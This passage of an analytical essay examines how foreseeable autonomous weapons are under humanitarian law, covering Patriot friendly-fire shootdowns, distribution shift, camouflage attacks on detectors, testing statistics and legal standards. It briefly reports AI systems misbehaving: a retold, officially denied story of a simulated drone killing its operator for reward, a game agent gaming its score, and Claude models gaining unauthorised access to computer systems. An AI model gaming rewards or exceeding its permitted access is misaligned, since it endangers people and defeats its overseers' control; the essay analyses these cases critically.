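States spent much of the twentieth century trying to make mines acceptable by controlling where and for how long they could explode. The ICRC traces the effort back to a 1907 convention on sea mines, which included rules requiring mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. A 1980 CCW protocol restricted landmines, and in 1996 states strengthened it by requiring fencing and monitoring and limiting how long mines could stay active. An overwhelming majority of states still thought this was not enough for anti-personnel mines, and in 1997 they chose to ban them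 completely. The ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines.

This is the best historical evidence against relying on the choice of place alone. Fences fall down, people lose the maps, and a mine can outlast the war it was laid in. But an anti-personnel mine has about the least selective trigger possible, while a ship's gun responds to behavior that few civilian objects show, and its crew can switch it off. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions allows for such differences by exempting weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if, among other conditions, each one can detect and engage a single target object and can destroy or deactivate itself electronically.

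### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

A more selective trigger and a trained crew can still both fail. Patriot is an American air-defence system that combines radars, launchers and control stations. During the invasion of Iraq, its crews had to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reported that the crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and that none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Patriot crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal much as the Harpy does.

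In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry into the accident. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they drew on the many models available worldwide. The Tornado's flight profile met these criteria when it began its descent. The inquiry board thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

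The Patriot crew saw a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They sent an IFF challenge, got no reply, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed, but they had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, and their missile killed the aircraft's pilot and navigator.

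The crew also knew little about what else was in the sky. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for an IFF mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the aircraft's crew did not know. A person launched the missile, and the "autonomous Patriot battery operation" that the inquiry lists among the contributory factors refers to the battery's isolation from headquarters.

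American and British officials emphasized different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that US Central Command blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause, and named the wide classification criteria and the rules of engagement as well as the IFF failure. If the crew did follow the rules, that supports the British explanation, because the rules then contributed to the error.

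On 2 April, Patriot missiles brought down an American F/A-18 near Karbala. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which also marked its path as a missile's. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was under attack. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Central Command did not explain in its summary why the operators had mistaken a plane for a faster missile. Agreement between operators is good evidence only if their errors are independent, and here the first battery had already told the centre that the object was a missile.

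The two shootdowns killed three people. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation would have suited a heavy missile attack. Instead, over 30 days, the batteries had nine missiles to engage amid some 41,000 coalition flights. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that the coalition had quickly gained control of the air, so the batteries were mostly observing allied planes. The situation was similar to the last row of the table, with few real targets and many objects that could be mistaken for them.

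Patriot engaged two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But if its targets are counted as those two aircraft and the nine missiles, 18% of them were friendly. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control and better communication between air-defence systems. It also recommended a working IFF system and safe corridors for returning aircraft, both of which would make friendly aircraft easier to tell from missiles.

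None of the dead were civilians, so the shootdowns do not show that anyone violated the principle of distinction. But a profile broad enough to cover a descending Tornado might also cover some civilian aircraft. A person approved the launches that killed the Tornado crew and Lieutenant White, but that did not save them. The incidents also show that supervision protects people only if the supervisor has time to think and information besides the machine's classification.

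Friendly fire of this kind still happens. During the American campaign against Iran in 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. Defense Daily's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* reports that all six crew members survived, and attributes the mistake to coalition forces working from unconnected pictures of the airspace. Automation's role is less clear. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* reported, before the investigation was complete, that some sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet and others a Patriot missile.

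### When the surroundings change after launch

A commander may also choose a suitable place that later becomes unsuitable. Suppose that the 20 civilian objects on the quiet coast are boats, and that the commander launches a radar-hunting munition at 5:30 a.m. At 7:00 the fishing fleet sails, adding 200 boats with navigation radars. The recogniser now flags 4.4 boats for every 4.75 enemy radars, and the share of correct flags falls from 92% to 52%.

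A one-hour limit on the search would have avoided the fleet, but the commander must find out when the boats sail to set a suitable limit. This is easy for a fishing fleet, but it is much harder to predict when families will flee a bombardment. The ICRC notes that changes in the situation become larger and more likely as the area grows, the operation lengthens and events move faster. An operator might notice the change in time and call off the strike, as the law requires when an attack turns out to be unlawful, but a fire-and-forget munition may have no operator.

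The enemy can also change the surroundings on purpose. The ICRC lists hacking and spoofing among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. A simple trigger is especially easy to fool. If a commander can state exactly which signal sets off the munition, an enemy who learns it can broadcast that signal from the roof of a school. The enemy would be committing a serious violation, but the children would still be in danger.

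### Does distinction govern weapons or their use?

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that distinction governs how people use weapons, and cases like the ship's gun fit that argument. A bomb cannot tell a soldier from a cleaner, but nobody thinks this alone makes bombs unlawful. The person who drops the bomb has to make the distinction. On this view, whether an autonomous weapon can be used lawfully depends on whether it is "predictable enough for a particular mission".

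Wood accepts that some mistakes will follow. Certain anti-tank weapons may strike construction or farm machinery, and an anti-radiation missile may home in on a civilian radar station. He argues that using an anti-tank weapon where there are civilian construction vehicles can still be lawful, for example if destroying the enemy's armour is critical, no more discriminating weapon is available, and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the advantage. The ICRC takes the opposite view of a very similar case, holding that activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes.

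Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, are usually inside with the soldiers, and he assumes that the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker could drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building and pose a small risk to the office workers next door. Or the attacker could send a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it might mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the attacker must choose the drone over the bomb, since the law requires attackers to minimise civilian harm.

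One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner because she is near the target, while the drone kills her because it has selected her as a target. Wood replies that a machine only executes a process and cannot violate the law. Any violation must lie in the attacker's choices, and with either weapon the attacker directs the strike at the command centre.

The disagreement depends on what counts as the attack. If the whole raid is one attack on one building, the cleaners' deaths are incidental to it. But if each engagement is a separate attack, as the ICRC holds, the commander launches several attacks on civilians and knows roughly how many there will be. States have not agreed on what an "attack" is for this purpose, so neither side can settle the disagreement just by citing the text.

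Wood's reply also seems to excuse too much. Suppose an officer sent soldiers into the building with orders to shoot anyone holding a long object, knowing that this would include the cleaners. Saying that the building was the target would be a poor defence, because the soldiers could have looked more carefully before firing. Wood could answer that the drone has no way to check more carefully, and that the bomb cannot distinguish between people at all. That is fair if these are the only two weapons available. But if the commander also has a drone whose operator confirms each shot, the ICRC points out that the rules on precautions may require using it.

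Wood rightly rejects the claim that no autonomous weapon can comply with the principle of distinction, since the ship's gun can. He goes too far when he writes that anti-missile systems aim at objects that "can, by definition, only be hostile". A missile flying at a ship is hostile by definition, but the weapon reacts to a radar track, and in 2003 one such track came from a friendly Tornado aircraft.

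### Tanks, radars and a borrowed bus

The ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature would leave less to each commander's judgement. The category generally includes tanks, warships, enemy weapons, military radars, armoured personnel carriers and fighter jets. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to restore this restriction, which earlier drafts of the CCW text contained.

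The ICRC had earlier given the example of a requisitioned vehicle, and the working paper adds a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops. Suppose an army borrows the bus at eight in the morning to take soldiers to the front. At nine, the enemy commander activates a munition with that model of bus in its target profile. By ten, the bus is back on its usual route, full of townspeople, and the munition detects it. The munition has behaved exactly as the commander predicted. A tank does not return to civilian use like the bus, so a judgement made about it at nine is much more likely to still be correct at ten.

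Objects that are military objectives by nature are also easier to recognise. The ICRC observes that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed to detect the signature of a particular type of submarine. But a weapon designed to detect the utility trucks used by enemy soldiers may well strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

The restriction would rule out some attacks that are lawful today. Wood notes that both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles for supplies, medical evacuation and rapid assaults. Pickup trucks carrying assault troops across an empty plain are military objectives because of how they are being used, and there may be no civilians for kilometres around. A ban on striking them with autonomous weapons might encourage armies to use more civilian vehicles. But this mixed use of civilian vehicles also supports the ICRC's case, because a pickup evacuating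 the wounded looks much like one carrying troops to an assault.

The restriction could also leave commanders with a worse weapon. If the command centre in Wood's example is in a requisitioned office building, it is a military objective by use, and the restriction would rule out the drone. So would the separate ban that the ICRC wants on autonomous weapons that target people. If the only alternative were the bomb, the two rules together would lead to the deaths of several cleaners and secretaries. This objection is real, but it is much weaker wherever the attacker has a weapon under direct human control that could carry out the attack.

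The restriction would also permit some unlawful strikes, such as those on an abandoned tank of no military value or a vehicle whose crew is trying to surrender. The ICRC claims only that the risk is significantly lower with these targets. A list of permitted targets limits what the weapon is meant to strike, but other objects may still match its target profile. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado meant to hit an anti-radiation missile, which is a military objective by nature.

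The ICRC therefore combines the restriction with human supervision, limits on the area, duration and number of strikes, and a ban on using these weapons where civilians or civilian objects are present. Together these limits would deal with most cases where a simple trigger goes wrong. But they are hard to meet in cities, where soldiers and civilians often share streets and buildings. A commander there may rarely find a time and place to use a simple autonomous weapon against a target on the ground, so a weapon that could take into account more of its surroundings would be especially attractive.

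## Why is a weapon that adapts harder to foresee?

Engineers cannot hand-write a rule for everything that might happen in a city. According to *Algorithmic fog of war*, an article on opaque AI and the law of armed conflict, sensors show only part of the scene, many other people and machines are active in it, and it can change while the software is still computing. Engineers therefore turn to models that learn patterns from data. These cope better with complicated scenes than hand-written rules do, but people find it harder to understand how the models reach a result or to foresee the next one.

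How much harder an adaptive weapon is to foresee depends on more than its software. In the 2020 UNIDIR study, Holland Michel asks what level of predictability is appropriate "in any given instance of use". Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) summarise that study and others in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, and describe predictability as neither static nor universally measurable. It depends partly on how well the operators understand the system and partly on where they use it. A drone that its test crew can predict over a desert range can be unpredictable to a new crew over a town.

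### Three kinds of adaptation

Fixed code can react to its surroundings without learning. A digital thermostat, for example, turns the heater off when a room is too hot and on when it is too cold. PAX cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who uses this example to show that there is no sharp line between ordinary software and AI. He asks whether a thermostat would become AI with 17 rules, or with 20. Much like the thermostat, the Harpy drone follows a rule that someone wrote before the flight when it breaks off a dive because a radar has stopped transmitting.

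An adaptive weapon responds to learned patterns as well as, or instead of, hand-written conditions. Usually the learning happens before anyone uses the weapon. Engineers give a model thousands of labelled images, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs mostly match the labels. Then the engineers stop the training and copy the weights into the weapon. The weights no longer change, so the model produces the same output for the same image on the weapon's first flight and its hundredth.

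A model can also keep adjusting its weights in the field. Two munitions that were identical when they left the factory might then respond differently to the same truck after a week at the front, because they had encountered different things.

Not every machine-learning weapon learns continuously like this, though people often claim so, and some of the vocabulary encourages the mistake. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* lists "post-deployment drift" among the problems of AI weapons, which sounds like a weapon that keeps changing itself. The term means that performance gets worse over time, which also happens to frozen models when the world around them changes.

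Fixed code is the best documented of the three kinds. Most of the autonomous weapons the ICRC described in 2019 used it, and IAI was still advertising one such weapon, the Harpy, in 2025. For learned targeting, the same article on military AI lists the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition that is widely used in Ukraine and reportedly has AI-based targeting. It also lists the Turkish Kargu and the Ukrainian Saker Scout as deployed, based on public data up to 2024. These weapons probably carry frozen models, but this is not certain because such reports rarely include details of how the software works. The vehicle recognisers that researchers tested in 2026 were frozen.

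There is no well-documented public case of a fielded weapon that changes, during a mission, which types of object it selects. The closest example is tracking software that updates its stored image of a target as the target turns. This is a narrow form of learning in flight, which helps the software follow a target that a person or another program has already selected. Militaries keep much of this work secret, so learning in the field may be more advanced than public evidence suggests. But most of the surprises described below can happen without such learning.

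### Surroundings the model has not met

UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) warns that poor, scarce or biased data can make military AI unpredictable and harmful. One common data problem is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested on and those it is used in. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ.

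Engineers distinguish several kinds of shift. Let x stand for what the sensor records, and y for whether the object is actually a military objective.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each x occurs | The correct y for a given x | Snow covers vehicles that the training images showed on grass |
| Label shift | How often each y occurs | What objects with a given y look like | The enemy loses four of its five radars |
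| Concept shift | The correct y for a given x | How often each x occurs | An army returns a borrowed bus to its civilian route |

Label shift lowers the share of correct flags, as on the quiet coast, whether the target profile is hand-written or learned. Concept shift also affects both kinds of profile, because the bus looks the same before and after the shift. Covariate shift is a particular problem for learned profiles. Snow does not affect a munition that responds only to a radio pulse, but a model trained on images may have learned to identify targets partly by the grass around them.

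Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much networks rely on the background when identifying vehicles in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. SAR can image the ground in any weather, by day or night. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and modern networks identify about 99% of them correctly. Shaya blanked out the vehicles, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, then trained and tested a network on what remained. The ground around each vehicle was distinctive enough for the network to identify the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

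The main test used a newer set of images with 40 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya trained the network on vehicles in two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on vehicles at a factory, in a city and in woodland. Accuracy was 96.8% on held-back images from the training scenes, but 22.8% in the new scenes. Covering the background raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the network had partly relied on patterns in the ground that did not hold elsewhere. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better in the new scenes, at 16.8%.

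Accuracy also depended on the viewing angle. Shaya trained networks on images taken from some angles above the horizon and tested them on images taken from others. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, average accuracy was 57%. At 30 degrees it fell to 39%, and at 45 degrees to 26%. A loitering munition may approach a vehicle from almost any angle, so its commander would need to know which angles the training images covered.

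This is a preprint by a single author, but the scene-change result is in line with the dataset's official baselines, which range from 12.9% to 33.6% for comparable networks. The task is also harder than most a weapon would face. Confusing two models of van counts as an error in the test but would make no legal difference in war, so 22.8% is not an estimate of how often a weapon would pick a lawful target. A commander should worry that anyone who had tested the recogniser only on sandstone and bare soil would have seen the 96.8% and thought it excellent, with no warning of the fall.

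Larger or more specialised models do not reliably solve the problem. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared software that finds landmines in images from drones and ground robots. Every detector did worse when conditions shifted, but some lost far more accuracy than others, and larger models did not consistently hold up better than smaller ones. Better engineering could therefore help, but a commander cannot infer a model's robustness from its size or its score in familiar conditions.

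Software can monitor a model in use for signs of shift, but a warning may come too late if the munition has already begun its dive. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that evaluations often leave out how long detection takes.

### An enemy who wants the weapon to fail

Unlike smoke or snow, an enemy can deliberately look for conditions in which a model fails. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers used simulation to design a camouflage pattern that misleads vehicle detectors, then printed it on film and covered a 1:18 scale model car with it. They photographed the car from various angles and distances and in different conditions. The camouflage succeeded in 66% to 73% of attempts, depending on the family of detection software. This was less than in simulation, mainly because the simulated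 scenes did not match the real ones. A pattern designed for an SUV also worked on a sports car and a minibus, so an enemy might not need a separate design for each vehicle.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports an even higher rate, with the detector missing every camouflaged vehicle. The researchers displayed the vehicles with a projector, partly on 3D-printed scenes, and photographed them with a phone. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing patterns that made eight programs significantly worse at detecting people in tests of drone reconnaissance. Earlier patterns of this kind were conspicuous to people, but the new ones are meant to fool human observers too, so a person watching the drone's video would be less likely to correct the software.

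These success rates may not carry over to a muddy vehicle at the front, where conditions differ greatly from tests with a toy car and a projector. All three experiments also made targets harder to detect, and a munition does no harm if it fails to detect a target.

Hiding targets can still put civilians at greater risk. If camouflage hides most of the enemy's trucks but no civilian ones, a larger share of the recogniser's flags will be wrong, as when the enemy switched off its radars on the quiet coast. A munition that keeps searching until it finds a target is then more likely to strike the wrong thing.

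Simple weapons are also easy to fool, but the commander of a simple munition knows which signal the enemy would have to imitate and can consider whether the enemy has the equipment to do it. With a learned model, neither the commander nor the engineers can list the patterns that would mislead it. *Algorithmic fog of war* mentions one defence, building some randomness into the weapon so that the enemy cannot work out how to manipulate it, but this also makes the weapon less predictable to its own commander.

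### Objectives met in unintended ways

PAX retells a story that a US Air Force officer made famous in 2023. In the story, an AI drone in a simulated test earned rewards for attacking air defences. Its human operator sometimes told it not to attack, which meant fewer rewards, so it killed the operator. The Air Force denied that the test took place. PAX replies that the story matters because it could have happened, but that possibility is weak evidence of how often real systems do such things.

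Better evidence comes from a computer game. In 2016 the OpenAI researchers Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game. They wanted it to win the race, but it received points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the program still scored about 20% more than human players.

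In a weapon, the fault might be much harder to spot. Suppose engineers train a targeting model in simulation with a reward of 10 points for each enemy radar it strikes and a penalty of 5 points for each civilian object. If the model puts the chance that an object is a radar at P, the expected score for a strike is

10P − 5(1 − P) = 15P − 5

The expected score for a strike is positive whenever P, the probability that the object is a military target, is above one third. A model that maximises its score will therefore strike an object that has a 60% chance of being civilian. The engineers included the penalty to make the weapon careful, but how careful it is depends on the size of the penalty. To make the model hold its fire whenever P is below 95%, they would need a penalty of 190 points.

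The calculation applies to systems that learn by pursuing a reward. A recogniser that learns only from labelled images has no plan to carry out, so it would not turn on its operator. It can still meet its objective in an unintended way. The network that identified vehicles from the ground around them scored highly but learned little of what its designers intended.

### Several systems at once

Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions among the parts of one weapon, or between several weapons, can set off unintended feedback loops. *Algorithmic fog of war* points out that programs outside the targeting software, such as those for movement or fuel, can affect what a weapon attacks. For example, if a navigation program selects a low route to save fuel, the camera captures vehicles from an angle that the training images did not cover.

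The ICRC considers swarms a particularly serious case because each additional machine adds interactions. A hypothetical swarm of ten munitions illustrates the problem, even though each of its rules is sensible by itself. Each munition scores the objects it sees out of 100 for their resemblance to a military truck. A score above 80 counts as a match, and the swarm may strike only if at least two munitions report a match. When a civilian bus comes into view, each munition has a 1% chance of scoring it above 80. If the ten scores are independent, the chance that two or more munitions report a match is about 0.4%.

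During trials, the engineers notice that the swarm misses too many partly hidden trucks, so they add a second rule. Once one munition has reported a match, the others need only 60 points to confirm it. This too seems reasonable, because a truck that one munition has seen clearly is probably there. Suppose each munition has a 20% chance of scoring the bus above 60. Although each munition still follows two short rules that anyone can read, the chance that the swarm will strike the bus is now about 8%, roughly 19 times as high as before.

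Real munitions running the same model and looking at the same bus would probably not make independent errors. If one mistakes the bus for a truck, the others are likely to do the same, so requiring two matches gives less protection than the 0.4% figure suggests. As with the Patriot batteries near Karbala, agreement adds little assurance when everyone receives the same misleading evidence.

### A new version

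Updates can change how a weapon behaves between missions, even if its model stays fixed during flight. Suppose the enemy starts using a new type of armoured vehicle. Engineers collect images of it, retrain the model and send out new weights. Because the weights have no separate part for each type of vehicle, the update may also change how the weapon responds to vehicles it previously recognised correctly.

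One of Shaya's experiments suggests how this could go wrong. When the test images came from an angle 45 degrees away from the nearest one in the training data, the network's accuracy was 22.4%. When most types of vehicle had training images from the test angle but a few did not, accuracy for those few fell to 9.0%, and the network assigned most of their images to the types it had been trained on from that angle. Shaya was studying incomplete image libraries, not updates to weapons, but an army would have such a library if it had photographed its enemy's vehicles from every side and civilian vehicles only from the road. Adding more pictures of tanks could then lead the model to label more unfamiliar civilian vehicles as tanks.

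### What 300 clean trials can show

Engineers try to find such problems by testing. If a weapon completes 300 trials without a failure, its true failure rate may still be above zero. The arithmetic shows how high it could plausibly be. If each trial has a chance p of failure, and the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians commonly look for the failure rate p that would give a weapon only a 5% chance of completing n trials without a failure. For small p, this value is about 3/n. With 300 trials it is 1%, since a weapon that fails once in every 100 uses has a 4.9% chance of completing them all without a failure. The testers can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

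Even with a failure rate below 1%, an army that uses 1,000 such munitions could see up to 10 failures. The trials must also be independent. Three hundred passes over the same tank in the same field on the same afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300. Shaya notes that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so a tester who split them at random between training and testing would test the network on images almost identical to those it had learned from.

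The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) includes this restriction in its definition of a predictable weapon, which is one that behaves as anticipated within the task limits for which it was designed. To cover everything inside those limits, testers might have to combine 20 types of vehicle, 8 viewing directions, 4 heights, 5 kinds of weather, 4 times of day, 6 kinds of terrain and 5 degrees of damage or concealment. That makes 384,000 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take about 115 million trials. The list leaves out smoke, passers-by and anything the enemy might think of. The ICRC adds that testers cannot know what percentage of the possible outputs they have covered.

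If similar conditions give similar results, testers don't need to test every combination and can instead draw a random sample from the conditions they expect. But this gives an average, which can hide a severe weakness. For example, if one expected situation in 200 is a smoke-filled street, and the weapon always fails there but nowhere else, its overall failure rate is 0.5%. A claim that it fails less than 1% of the time would be true, and there is a 22% chance that 300 random trials would not include a smoke-filled street. The weapon could therefore be certified and still fail every time a commander uses it in the smoke-filled streets of a burning town.

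Simulation allows many more trials, but it has to resemble the place where the weapon will be used. The camouflage researchers had less success when they moved from simulated scenes to a model car, and a weapon could lose accuracy in the same way. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* also describes how engineers who keep adjusting a system until it does well in one test environment can make it worse in others. A weapon trained on images from many climates, including the tropics, might still do badly there if it was field-tested only in temperate Europe.

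The definition of success in a test also matters. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) evaluated ready-made models on new military imagery. It combined cars, buses, military trucks and tanks into a single class called "vehicle" so that models trained on civilian data could be compared. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can find vehicles, but a model could get a perfect score without being able to tell a tank from a bus.

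An update weakens all these results, because the 300 clean trials were run on the old version. Engineers can run the new version on stored images within hours and compare its answers with the old one's. This will catch many faults, but flight trials take much longer, and armies at war have little time. Learning in the field is a bigger problem, because each adjustment to the weights produces an untested version. This may happen over enemy territory, where nobody can stop to run trials.

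### What developers said in 2026

In February 2026, Amodei (2026) explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* why Anthropic, the company he heads, would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models in weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. He wrote that "frontier AI systems", meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not object to such weapons in principle and wrote that they might one day prove critical for national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

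The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes how the Pentagon reportedly wanted AI companies to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes", and how Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems and to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic later repeated that using current models in fully autonomous weapons would endanger American soldiers as well as civilians.

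When a company risks losing a large customer by calling its own product unreliable, the claim is somewhat believable. Still, neither statement includes a failure rate or describes a test, so outsiders cannot check how unreliable the models were or in which tasks. The claim is also about large general-purpose models. The software that recognises vehicles on a small drone has a much narrower job and may be more or less reliable at it. The claim does not show whether models released since are reliable either, although greater capability has not made models dependably restrained. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

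### Is the simple weapon always easier to foresee?

The discussion so far suggests that a weapon becomes less predictable as it becomes more complex, and the ICRC says so directly, including about rule-based software that combines several sensors. Simple rules can also produce behaviour that is hard to foresee. In a well-known example devised by the computer scientist Christopher Langton in 1986, an imaginary ant walks on a grid of white squares. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, and each time it changes the colour of the square and steps forward. For about 10,000 steps it leaves an irregular pattern, and then it begins to build a straight path that continues indefinitely. A person can learn the rules in a minute but would still have to run the program to discover the path. The ten munitions and the bus are a milder example of simple rules producing behaviour that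 is hard to foresee.

Complex software can also perform very consistently. Shaya trained each network three times from different random starting points. On MSTAR, accuracy averaged 99.1%, and the three results typically differed by about a tenth of a percentage point. In the new scenes, where the networks failed, accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of 22.8%. Nobody could have explained every answer, but anyone who had tested the networks in the right scenes could have predicted roughly how many they would get wrong.

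An accuracy rate describes a group of cases. If a recogniser is right 97% of the time and classifies 200 objects, a commander can expect about six mistakes, usually between two and eleven, but cannot predict which objects it will get wrong. Mistakes may also cluster, since smoke that causes errors at one end of a street will probably cause them at the other. With a hand-written trigger, the commander can foresee each dive but not how many dives will endanger people.

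For this reason, a weapon with less predictable behaviour can have more foreseeable effects. In the example of the munition that hunts radars, the commander knows only that civilians will be close to a radar between 5 and 60 times in every 100. The simple version dives every time, so if it meets 100 radars, between 5 and 60 of its strikes will endanger civilians. The version with a camera holds its fire in 90% of the cases where people are present, so if it meets the same 100 radars, between 0.5 and 6 strikes will endanger civilians. The commander can foresee the harm from this version within much narrower limits, despite being unable to read the conditions under which it strikes.

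The advantage depends on the camera recognising people in 90% of cases. A camera tested on open farmland might recognise them in only 30% of cases over a shelled town, which would widen the range to between 3.5 and 42. That is still better than the simple version, but the upper limit is seven times as high as the one the commander relied on at launch.

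## How much must a commander be able to foresee?

The commander of the munition with a camera may know roughly how many of its strikes will endanger civilians, but not which ones. Lawyers disagree about whether this is enough foresight, partly because no treaty states how much an attacker needs.

### What the treaties ask for

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I bans indiscriminate attacks. This implicitly requires some prediction, because people cannot direct a weapon at a military objective or limit its effects without an idea of what it will do. Germ warfare is the classic case of effects without limits, because an army can release a disease inside an enemy barracks but cannot keep it out of the next village. The size of an autonomous weapon's explosion is usually well known, but where and when it will happen is uncertain.

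The proportionality rule also depends on a forecast, since it compares the harm an attacker may expect with the advantage he or she anticipates. It is harder to apply when the forecast is very uncertain. Suppose one weapon kills two civilians every time an army uses it, while another kills none in 19 uses out of 20 and 40 in the other. Both kill two civilians per use on average. Article 51(5)(b) does not settle whether the expected harm from the second weapon is two deaths, or whether the commander must also ask if the advantage would justify 40. The rule is even harder to apply when a commander has no basis for any estimate, because not knowing the harm does not justify counting it as zero.

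### What states and lawyers agree on

In 2023 Bruun and colleagues examined how far IHL settles these questions, using states' submissions and the discussions at the SIPRI workshop. They found broad agreement that the law does not demand certainty. Commanders must decide in good faith on the information reasonably available to them. Workshop participants thought that users should at least know what the weapon might strike, what makes it fire, how its surroundings affect it, how they can intervene, how it might go wrong, and any other facts relevant to whether the attack is lawful. Several thought it unrealistic to expect users to know in detail how engineers had programmed it.

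There is much less agreement on how sure the user has to be. IHL sets no maximum failure rate for weapons and no minimum accuracy for recognising targets. States and experts have suggested that users be "reasonably certain" or "sufficiently certain", but neither phrase rules out any particular figure. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol is stricter about identifying targets, since it requires commanders to seek more information even if they have only slight doubt. A commander who is unsure about a building can send a scout, but with a fire-and-forget munition, the doubt arises when the munition reaches its target and the commander can no longer seek more information.

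The participants also disagreed about what a "specific military objective" is. Lawyers have traditionally taken it to mean a single person or object that the attacker has identified. Some participants would accept a class of targets, such as tanks. Others warned that the Protocol forbids attackers to treat several separate objectives in a town as a single one. The United States accepts that a commander may not know of particular targets when activating a weapon, as long as the weapon strikes only what fits its target profile within a set area. On this view, the commander may be unsure when and where the weapon will strike but must know what kind of target it will strike. This standard is workable when the profile is written by hand. Nobody can tell exactly what a learned profile includes, so a commander who uses one is also partly unsure what kind of target the weapon will strike.

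Participants found extreme cases easier to judge, and generally agreed that a weapon that "targets everything that moves" would be indiscriminate by nature. A handful said the same of any weapon that keeps learning after launch, however it is used. A few others replied that such learning might make a weapon more reliable if engineers tested and reviewed the capability first, although anything the weapon then learned in battle would still be untested.

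The required level of foresight also determines which deaths count as accidents. According to Bruun and colleagues, states and experts appear to agree that an unintended incident is not a violation if nobody intended or foresaw the error and the attacker had taken enough care. Suppose a weapon misidentifies 1 civilian vehicle in 100, as its tests predicted, and destroys a family's car. States have spoken of "accidents", "malfunctions" and "technical errors" without making clear whether these mean the same thing, and it is doubtful that any of them fits a weapon that performed as expected. Since the commander knew the error rate, it seems wrong to call the error unforeseen only because nobody knew which car would be hit.

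### What a court would have to prove

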